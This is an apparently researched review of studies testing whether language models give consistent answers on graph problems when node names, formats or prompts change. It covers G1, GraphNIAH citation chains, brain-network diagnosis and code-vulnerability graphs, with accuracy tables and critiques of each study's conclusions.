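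The models also trained on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes and ranked graphs of up to 150. With adjacency lists, Phi-4-mini's rank correlation with the true values fell from 0.98 to 0.75 (1 is a perfect ranking), while Qwen2.5 3B's levelled off between about 0.85 and 0.89. This decline is gentler than the one NLGift found, but ranking is a less strict test than exact match. Every prompt stated the numbers of nodes and edges, which alone determine two of the 12 properties, density and average degree, and give a good clue to several others.

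More varied training examples alone don't remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on all eight versions of each GRIT graph, and its accuracy when answering in text still fell from 37.1% to 27.3% on new names and stories. They also tested their models, without further training, on questions from Luo and colleagues' GraphInstruct. The text-only model scored 32.8%, the one that could call graph software scored 92.1%, and GRAIN, which added reinforcement learning, scored 97.1%. Most of that improvement came from calling the software.

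## Whether graph-trained models treat equivalent inputs alike

Herbst and colleagues tested whether models with and without graph training give the same answer when the same graph is written differently. They took 49 kinds of graph question with 100 graphs each, rewrote the graphs in dozens of ways, and collected over 1.5 million answers from six open models. Two were Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and two were G1 models, which are the same Qwen models after training on graph problems. The other two, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, are larger reasoning models with no special graph training. Comparing Qwen with G1 is the most informative, because they differ only in the training.

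### How G1 was trained

G1's training questions come from a dataset called Erdős, which has 2,000 training questions for each of its 50 tasks. Each graph has 5 to 35 nodes and is cut from a real network, and ordinary graph software supplies or checks the answers.

*G1* describes training in two stages. First, Qwen2.5 32B wrote solutions to some of the questions, and the smaller Qwen models trained on about 4,500 that reached the right answer. The smaller models then trained for 300 steps with GRPO. They received a reward of 1 for a correct number and partial credit for a partly correct set, and a program checked their answers to questions with several valid answers. Average accuracy on the Erdős test questions rose from 22.7% to 59.8% for the 3B model and from 32.1% to 66.2% for the 7B model, compared with 64.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

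Every training prompt used an edge list with numbered nodes. The edges came in breadth-first order from node 1, so a typical list begins (1, 7), (1, 12), (1, 6). Training had no equivalent of GRAIN's invariance reward, so the model was not rewarded for giving the same answer when the node names or graph format changed.

*G1* tests transfer to new formats on two other benchmarks. On GraphArena, which gives nodes people's names, G1-7B scored 41.1% and Qwen 7B scored 28.8%. On GraphWiz, G1-7B scored 57.1% and Qwen 7B scored 44.7%. These gains show that the training helps outside Erdős, but both benchmarks still describe graphs by listing connected pairs. They also use different graphs and some different tasks from Erdős, so the results can't show how much accuracy G1 loses when only the format changes.

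### New node numbers

Herbst and colleagues gave each Erdős graph ten random renumberings and sorted the edges each time, so that shuffled edges wouldn't affect the result. They measured sensitivity in two ways, which gave opposite results.

One measure was the change in accuracy between the original numbering and the new ones. On some tasks this change was larger for G1 than for Qwen, and the clearest example is bipartite matching. A bipartite graph has two groups of nodes, with edges only between the groups, and a maximum matching is the largest possible set of edges that share no nodes. Here is one graph under two numberings:

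```
As in Erdős    (1, 4), (2, 4), (2, 5), (3, 5)
               Groups: 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5
Renumbered     (1, 2), (2, 5), (4, 5), (3, 4)
               Groups: 1, 3, 5 and 2, 4
```

In Erdős, the nodes in each group always had consecutive numbers, so a model could find the groups by splitting the numbers at the right point instead of tracing the edges. Herbst and colleagues suggest that G1 learned this shortcut in training, which would explain why its accuracy dropped after renumbering. Random renumbering exposes this kind of leak in a benchmark.

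The arrangement of the text may also have helped, because numerical order puts all of one group's lines before the other's. With adjacency lists that kept the original node numbers, G1-3B got 26.2% of the matching questions right when the nodes appeared in numerical order and 6.4% when everything was shuffled.

The other measure was how much a model's answers varied across the ten renumberings, for questions with a numerical answer. For one graph, with answers $a_1, \dots, a_{10}$, this can be written as

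$$s = \frac{\max_i a_i - \min_i a_i}{R},$$

where $R$ is the range of answers for that task. If a model's count of triangles in one graph varies between 4 and 10, and the range for the task is 60, the spread is 0.1. Qwen's answers generally had a larger spread than G1's. Herbst and colleagues therefore conclude that fine-tuning reduces sensitivity to relabelling, but they add that most of the reduction reflects better performance and not true invariance.

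They are right to add this, because high accuracy alone can produce a small spread. A model that is always right has a spread of zero. If a model gets each of ten versions of a graph right independently with probability 0.5, it will get all ten right on about 0.1% of graphs, and its answers will usually vary on the rest. If the probability is 0.95, it will get all ten right on about 60% of graphs. The second model looks far more invariant, even if its wrong answers depend on the numbering just as much as the first model's.

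A fairer test would compare the spread on graphs where both models are about equally accurate. The "Challenging" group of tasks comes closest, because training sometimes reduced the spread there without improving accuracy much. The smaller spread could reflect real invariance, or G1 could have been giving a typical answer regardless of the graph.

### Listing the edges differently

The next set of tests kept the original numbers and changed the data structure or the order of its entries. These are some of G1-7B's accuracies in percent:

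| Task | Edge list, grouped by node | The same, each edge twice | Edge list, fully shuffled | Adjacency list | Adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the edges | 96.4 | 16.7 | 87.5 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Density | 98.2 | 13.3 | 90.9 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Degree | 96.7 | 44.8 | 87.7 | 93.3 | 58.0 |
| Has a cycle | 85.1 | 61.5 | 73.5 | 58.1 | 45.0 |
| List neighbours | 98.5 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
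| Breadth-first search | 98.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 34.0 |

(Density is the share of possible edges that are present. All the columns except the last are averages over ten random orders of whatever the format left unsorted.)

The biggest losses are on counting edges and on density, which depends on the edge count. Herbst and colleagues suggest that these tasks suit edge lists and that repeating the edges makes the text longer and dilutes the useful information. Double counting is a simpler explanation. Adjacency lists and matrices also record each edge twice, once for each endpoint, and G1-7B counted badly in all three formats that do this but scored at least 87% in both formats that give each edge once. The prompt for the repeated list explained that each edge appears in both directions, but a model trained on lists where every pair is a new edge could easily fail to halve the total.

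Double counting would also explain the other rows. When an edge list repeats each edge, counting the pairs that contain a node gives twice its degree. An adjacency list puts the node's neighbours on a single line, so counting them gives the right degree. Repeated edges hardly affected listing neighbours or breadth-first search, which involve no counting. The explanation is less certain for cycles, but a model might mistake an edge listed in both directions for a cycle because it can look like a route out and back.

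Qwen 7B already treated equivalent inputs differently before graph training. It counted the edges correctly in 78% of sorted edge lists but only 21% of sorted adjacency lists.

Accuracy fell sharply with the adjacency matrix, even on tasks that don't involve counting edges. To list a node's neighbours, a model has to find the ones in a row of digits and work out which column each is in, and being off by one column gives the wrong node. Part of the drop occurs because this takes more steps than copying names from a list.

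Shuffling an edge list also makes the procedure longer. Accuracy fell much less with shuffled adjacency lists, which still keep each node's neighbours on one line. Herbst and colleagues found that shuffled edges hurt the G1 models most on average, and they call these models the most brittle.

This may say more about their starting scores than about their training. Here are the same tests for both 7B models:

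| Task | Qwen 7B: ordered | Shuffled | G1-7B: ordered | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the edges | 78.0 | 43.1 | 96.4 | 87.5 |
| List neighbours | 72.0 | 52.1 | 98.5 | 84.7 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 12.0 | 6.5 | 58.0 | 35.1 |

Qwen lost more points than G1 on the two tasks it could already do fairly well. It lost fewer on spanning trees, where it originally scored only 12 points. As a share of the original score, Qwen lost more than G1 on all three tasks. An average over 49 tasks makes Qwen look robust because it includes many tasks that Qwen almost always gets wrong in any order.

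### Four syntaxes

The syntax tests compared the ordinary Erdős text with JSON and with code for two Python libraries, NetworkX and PyTorch Geometric (PyG). G1-7B did best with the Erdős text on 28 of the 49 tasks. Qwen 7B, which had no graph training that would favour that format, did best with JSON on 24 tasks.

To summarise the differences, Herbst and colleagues took the standard deviation of each model's four scores on a task and averaged it over all the tasks:

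| Model | Average standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| G1-3B | 9.7 |
| G1-7B | 10.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 6.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 5.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.5 |

These figures are smaller than the gap between the best and worst formats. For example, if three formats scored the same and a fourth scored lower, a standard deviation of 10 would mean a gap of at least 20 points.

That example is close to what happened, because PyG caused most of G1's variation. Its code stores edges in two rows, with all the starting nodes in one and all the end nodes in the other. The five-node graph from the first section looks like this:

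```
edge_index = [[0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 3],
              [1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1]]
```

To find the neighbours of node 1, a reader has to find it in positions 2, 3 and 7 of the top row, then look up the same positions in the bottom row. In a graph with 33 edges, each row has 66 numbers, so a model has to match entries that are 66 numbers apart. Herbst and colleagues blame this extra searching and counting for the poor results.

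PyG changes more than the syntax, because it separates each edge's endpoints and lists every edge twice. Listing edges twice was enough to ruin G1's edge counts in plain text. G1-3B counted the edges correctly 97% of the time with the Erdős text and with JSON, but 11% of the time with PyG. Much of G1's apparent sensitivity to syntax is probably sensitivity to how the edges are arranged.

The results for single tasks also need some caution because each score comes from one run on 100 graphs. Herbst and colleagues found that a tiny change in the setting for sampling randomness changed every model's average by no more than a point, but moved Qwen's score on some tasks by up to 15 points.

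### Are larger models more robust?

GPT-OSS-120B averaged 88% with each of the three formats other than PyG. Herbst and colleagues conclude that larger models appear more robust, and the GPT-OSS models did vary least. But besides size, they differ from Qwen and G1 in model family and training, and they reason at length before answering, here at the "medium" setting. GPT-OSS-120B took about 32 seconds per question on one graphics processor, compared with 1.2 seconds for G1-7B.

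Comparisons within a model family hold most of these differences fixed, and they give little evidence that size is the cause. The average standard deviation was almost the same for the two Qwen models and slightly higher for the larger G1 model than for the smaller one. It fell with size only for the two GPT-OSS models, but higher accuracy may explain some of that fall, since the scores of a model that gets nearly 100% in every format can't vary much. Running one GPT-OSS model at low, medium and high reasoning effort would show how much of the robustness comes from reasoning, and testing a large Qwen model without graph training would help isolate the effect of size.

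Fully shuffling the edge list also cut GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 81% to 45% on maximum flow and from 96% to 70% on bipartite matching. The cause is unclear, especially because the shuffle hardly changed the model's accuracy on most other tasks.

Repeating edges in a shuffled list lowered these models' accuracy too. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 98% to 66% on counting connected components, and from 97% to 60% on deciding whether a graph is Eulerian, meaning it has a closed route using every edge exactly once. Such a route requires every node to have an even degree. Counting each edge twice makes every degree even, which would turn many "no" answers into "yes". GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell less on the Eulerian question, from 100% to 81%.

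### Twelve tasks about eigenvalues

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether graph training helps with a new kind of problem. They wrote 12 tasks about a graph's spectrum, which is the set of eigenvalues of a matrix that describes it. An eigenvalue of a matrix $A$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies

$$Av = \lambda v.$$

The adjacency matrix of the five-node graph has eigenvalues of about 2.17, 0.31, 0, −1 and −1.48. Relabelling the nodes doesn't change them. They help describe how well connected a network is and how quickly something spreads through it.

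The answers are mostly decimals, so the tests measured the size of the errors instead of exact matches. One measure divides a model's average error by the average error from always guessing the mean of the correct answers. A value below 1 beats that guess, and lower is better. These are some of the results on 100 graphs:

| Task | Qwen 7B | G1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connected components | 1.57 | 0.58 |
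| Sum of squared eigenvalues | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Algebraic connectivity | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Top eigenvector centrality | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| Graph energy | 1.04 | 4.34 |
| Estrada index | 26.64 | 4.29 |
| Natural connectivity | 11.58 | 14.96 |

(Graph energy adds up the absolute eigenvalues. The Estrada index adds up their exponentials, so one bad guess can produce an enormous error.)

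G1-7B beat the constant guess on 6 of the 12 tasks, and Qwen 7B beat it on 4. Two of G1's six wins were by only 1%. G1's best result, on the number of connected components, is weak evidence of transfer because Erdős includes that task. The number can be found from the eigenvalues, but a model can count the components without calculating any eigenvalues.

On another measure, a percentage error from 0 to 100, G1 looks better than Qwen on the three hardest tasks, averaging 40 against 51. Nearly all of the difference comes from eigenvector centrality, which scores nodes by how well connected their neighbours are. G1's error on that task was 48 and Qwen's was 80, but G1 was still barely better than always guessing the mean. Over all 12 tasks, G1-7B had the lower percentage error on 7 and Qwen 7B on 5.

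In the calculations it got wrong, G1-7B often began with the right method and then replaced the difficult part with an estimate. In one answer about the Estrada index, it wrote out the formula, gave 54.24 as the result and added that the value was "illustrative". In another, it copied a five-node graph correctly into a matrix but then got two of the five degrees wrong, though it answers about 97% of ordinary degree questions correctly. Every later step used those degrees, so even a perfect eigenvalue calculation would have given the wrong answer.

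## Real networks and current models

The failures persist on real networks and in models from 2026, though not always in the same form. Researchers have tested these models on citation records, brain scans and computer programs. The best ones can search texts far longer than GPT-3.5 could read, but they still fail to follow long paths, and some change their answers when the prompt's form changes. These tests are more direct than NLGift's real-world questions, which contained no written-out graph.

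### Citation chains in 200,000 tokens

*GraphNIAH* tests eight models released in 2026 on real citations between scientific papers. All the papers date from April 2026 or later, after the models' training data ends, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the links. For each question, a program picks a chain of papers, each citing or cited by the next. The number of papers in the chain is the question's depth. The program adds a dead-end chain of the same length at each end, then attaches more papers until the network has 100 to 250 papers. It builds at least one separate network in the same way and mixes everything with unrelated text, up to a limit of 200,000 tokens.

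A model can follow a citation in either direction, but the prompt records it only under the paper that does the citing:

```
Title: B     References: A, C
Title: D     References: C
```

Paper A is connected to D because B cites both A and C, and D also cites C. A and C have no entries of their own, so a reader starting from A has to search every reference list for A's title. An ordinary adjacency list would put each link under both papers, so the reader could find A's links in a single lookup.

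Each question asks whether one paper can be reached from another, which of four papers can be reached, or how many papers can be reached. This table gives percent accuracy across all three kinds of question, with 100 questions per cell. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 16 | Depth 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87 | 83 | 87 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 75 | 56 | 54 |
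| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 62 | 57 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75 | 56 | 47 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 65 | 48 | 42 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66 | 39 | 37 | 34 |

(The two smaller Qwen3.5 models did about as well as Luna.)

The averages hide a strong bias towards "no" in GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. At depth 32, Sol correctly answered "no" to all 22 yes/no questions about unconnected papers, but it recognised only 1 of the 21 real connections. Luna recognised none at depth 16 or 32. A correct "no" should require searching everything reachable from the first paper, but a model that stops searching early and answers "no" is also marked correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash erred in the other direction, answering "yes" at depth 32 to every connected pair and to 14 of the 22 unconnected ones.

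These models failed on much shorter paths than the reasoning models that Rameshkumar and colleagues tested on generated graphs, where accuracy reached zero only at a lookahead of about 100 or more. The difference probably comes more from GraphNIAH's format and test settings than from its use of real data. GraphNIAH names its nodes with full paper titles, places them within other text and lists each link in one place, and its main tests used low reasoning effort.

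When building the networks, the program rejects any paper that would create a cycle, which leaves exactly one route between any two connected papers. Real citation networks usually have many routes, some of them short, so a question at depth 32 is a stress test rather than a typical request.

### Counting what can be reached

Luna and all three Qwen3.5 models got every counting question wrong. Under exact match, missing one paper in 250 makes an answer wrong, but these models were far off. In a separate set of 100 counting questions, Luna's typical answer was 30% of the true number and the smallest Qwen model's was 16%, evidently because both stopped long before they had found everything.

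Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 79% of its counts exactly right in networks of 100 papers and 25% in networks of 250. If its chance of missing each paper had been the same at both sizes, it would have got about 55% right in the larger networks. So it probably became less reliable per paper as the search went on, though each percentage comes from only 30 to 40 questions. The depth of the network made no consistent difference, which makes sense because a full count has to cover every branch.

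### An option that was never correct

Luna and the smallest Qwen model did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, getting 68% and 72% right. One of the four papers was always reachable, so a model never had to conclude that there was no path. *GraphNIAH* tests whether this mattered by adding a fifth option to the same 100 questions. This option, that none of the papers was reachable, was never correct.

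| Model | Four options | With "none" added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 72 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 | 97 |

Luna chose the new option 85 times and Qwen 84 times, but neither model got any extra questions right. Their responses were about half as long as before, which supports the paper's explanation that they stop searching sooner when a negative answer is available.

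The model may have given some of its original correct answers without finding a path. Papers linked by citations tend to cover similar topics, so it could have picked the title that sounded closest to the first paper's. With "none" on the list, it no longer had to guess. Either way, this is one of the clearest demonstrations of brittleness in a 2026 model, because the graph and the correct answer stayed the same, and the extra option should not have changed the choice of a model that had found the path.

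### Changes that made little difference

The type of unrelated text had no reliable effect. The program filled the prompts with computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages or more citation networks. Across the five types, Luna scored 41% to 50% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 72% to 88%. Gemini's best score came with essays, but those prompts were also the shortest, averaging about 139,000 tokens versus 155,000 to 189,000 for the others. With 100 questions per type, the test could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

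Extra citation networks did no particular harm, although similar-looking distractors badly hurt models in GSM-DC. This is probably because the GSM-DC distractors could depend on quantities in the solution, so a model could reach them while working towards the answer. No citation leads from the first paper to a separate network, so a model that follows the links will never enter one.

Longer prompts didn't reduce accuracy much either. As the limit rose from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, but this could be chance because there were only 50 questions at the longer lengths. Luna's accuracy showed no clear trend.

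More reasoning effort helped Luna but not Gemini or Qwen. Luna's accuracy rose from 38% at low effort to 48% at high effort. It gained ten correct answers and lost none, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance, but high effort used eight times as many output tokens. This test did not include GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose scores might rise with more effort.

### Region names and numbers in brain networks

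Roy and Saifuddin changed the form of real graphs more directly in their study of ADHD. Each person's graph listed the 667 strongest positive links between brain regions. A link's strength was the correlation between activity in the two regions. The region names were absent, listed in a separate key, or written into every link. The strengths were given as raw correlations or as z-scores, which show how far a link is above or below its average across the people in the study.

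The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna diagnosed ADHD in the 280 people who had it and in the 488 who did not, in percent:

| Region names | Strengths | People with ADHD | People without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correlations | 36 | 33 |
| Separate key | Correlations | 53 | 58 |
| In every link | Correlations | 34 | 34 |
| None | Z-scores | 42 | 46 |
| Separate key | Z-scores | 95 | 94 |
| In every link | Z-scores | 97 | 97 |

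Luna diagnosed between about a third and nearly all of the people, depending on the form of the text. With each form, it diagnosed people who were ill and people who were not at almost the same rate.

The names had no consistent effect across the six models. With raw correlations, adding a key raised Qwen3's rate of correct ADHD diagnoses from 44% to 80% but lowered the rate for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 51% to 46%. So the results don't show that models simply recall which regions are associated with ADHD.

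Z-scores made every model diagnose ADHD more often. They add information about other people, so they change more than the format. They may also make a healthy brain look unusual. The list includes only links that are strong in that person, so most of the listed z-scores are probably above average.

Luna diagnosed ADHD poorly even though it could read the graph. When Roy and Saifuddin asked it for the 20 regions with the most links, it got at least 60% of them right for 77% of people. It reached the equivalent mark for 98% of people when asked about links between larger brain systems. Llama 3.1 8B did not reach 60% for anyone on the first task. The links themselves may contain little information about ADHD.

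Roy and Saifuddin found that clinically important regions mattered no more than random ones, but they tested this on a summary rather than the full graph. The prompt listed a person's 20 most connected regions, and they replaced 5 or 10 of these, either clinically important or randomly chosen, with less connected ones. Some models changed many diagnoses and others almost none. The two kinds of replacement had clearly different effects in only 5 of 36 comparisons, and replacing 10 regions did not consistently have a larger effect than replacing 5.

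The models' explanations were no more reliable. In a small manual check, two people each had a single link within an attention network, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated this as typical of a healthy person in one case and of ADHD in the other.

### Missing links and shuffled links

A model can look up parts of a graph instead of receiving it as one block of text. Finkelshtein and colleagues compared three ways of giving a model access to 14 real networks, including networks of citations, web pages and products. The task was node classification, which means identifying a node's category from its text, its links and the known categories of other nodes. In the prompting version, the prompt included everything up to two links from the node. In the tools version, the model retrieved one item at a time, such as a node's neighbours. In the code version, it wrote short queries to a table of the whole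 graph. The main model was OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025.

Finkelshtein and colleagues conclude that code works best overall, with especially large gains on long texts. Its clearest advantage is that it shortens the prompt. On a network of Wikipedia pages, the two-link prompt averaged 1.16 million tokens, which exceeds o4-mini's limit of 200,000, while the code version used 57,000. The gain in accuracy is smaller when the other prompt fits within the limit. Code scored 82.2% on those pages, compared with 80.8% for a prompt with a sample of the neighbours.

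They then deleted links at random. Code stayed accurate, while prompting, in their words, "collapses". That word is too strong for some of the networks. With every link gone, the prompt contains only the node's own text, and o4-mini still scored 64% on Cora, 68% on ArXiv and 82% on Cornell's web pages, compared with 83%, 74% and 84% with all the links in place. The code version also has an advantage unrelated to reasoning, because it can still look up the text and category of any other node in the table.

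Cutting the text short mattered most on the Cornell pages, where only 12% of links join pages of the same kind, and deleting links mattered most on Cora and ArXiv.

False links did much more damage than missing ones. In a separate test, Finkelshtein and colleagues shuffled the links so that each node's neighbours were random. These are the accuracies in percent with true and then shuffled links:

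| Method | Cora | ArXiv | Cornell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text only | 64 / 64 | 68 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| Prompt, one link away | 82 / 58 | 74 / 62 | 81 / 74 |
| Prompt, two links away | 83 / 45 | 74 / 47 | 84 / 60 |
| Tools | 74 / 56 | 68 / 60 | 91 / 72 |
| Code | 85 / 57 | 74 / 59 | 93 / 73 |

When the links were shuffled, every method that used them did worse than the text-only prompt. It was reasonable to trust the links, since the prompt presented them as true. But most true links in Cora join papers on the same subject, and a model that can write code could have checked whether the shuffled links did too. Any checking it did was not enough to match the text-only prompt.

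Code also gave perfect answers on shortest paths in 50-node random graphs, as expected from GraphGym's results with code. The prompting version made large errors on paths longer than two links, but it was shown only the nodes within two links, so the comparison doesn't measure its ability to search.

### Programs written as graphs

Computer programs can also be written as graphs, and the choice of format can matter in practice. Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026), in *Representation Matters*, asked Qwen3.6-plus whether 107 functions from real C and C++ projects contained a particular kind of security flaw, which about half did. The study compared the source code with three graphs of each function. A syntax tree shows how the parts of the code nest, a control-flow graph shows the order in which statements can run, and a dependence graph shows which statements affect others.

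Qwen was right 53.5% of the time with source code alone, barely better than always answering "vulnerable", and 83.2% of the time with the syntax tree and dependence graph together. Every version that included a graph beat the source code alone. Adding the source to a graph tended to lower accuracy, from 72.1% to 69.3% for the syntax tree and from 69.0% to 65.7% for the dependence graph, though differences this small could be due to chance.

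Stoltman and colleagues suggest that the extra code dilutes the relevant evidence. Their results show that changing the input can greatly affect a 2026 model's performance, but not that graph structure caused the difference. The graphs covered only the function in question and included pieces of its code as labels. The source prompts were twice as long on average and probably included much of the surrounding file. The study limited prompts to 50,000 characters, and 44% of the source prompts exceeded the limit and lost material, compared with 11% of the graph-only prompts.

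The prompts left out much of the graphs' structure. They listed at most 15 dependencies and did not say what kind each one was. The improvement may have come from a shorter, tidier list of the relevant code rather than from the graph structure. Testing a prompt with only the function's source, cut to the same length, would help to separate these explanations. The study also used one model and asked each question once.

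### GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude 5

None of these studies gave a GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5 model the same graph in two formats or with two sets of names. The closest evidence on those models comes from a general reliability test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people can answer. Within a set, the questions differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. The main score is the chance that a model gets all four questions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all.

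| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and rule-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual tries right but averaged 86% on the stricter score. If their errors had been spread evenly and independently across all tries, the stricter score would have been about 60%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions.

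Among the 12 best models, most sets with any failure had just one question that the model got wrong at least once, and it answered the other three correctly every time. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. This pattern may not be brittleness, because the variants can have different answers and may not be equally hard. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and the rest came from answers that varied between identical runs.

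The exam provides little evidence about graph problems. It has no questions about nodes and edges, and its "graph" questions are about reading charts. Misreading pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, a problem that doesn't arise when the graph is text. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on everyday questions.

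The near-perfect scores on maths and rule-following suggest that the best of these models can carry out short procedures very consistently when given time to reason. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score in that category dropped from 97.5% to 55.1%. More effort also raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's overall exam score from 39.6% to 56.8%, but had not helped it search citation networks. Reliability on short puzzles is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will handle a long search through a graph.
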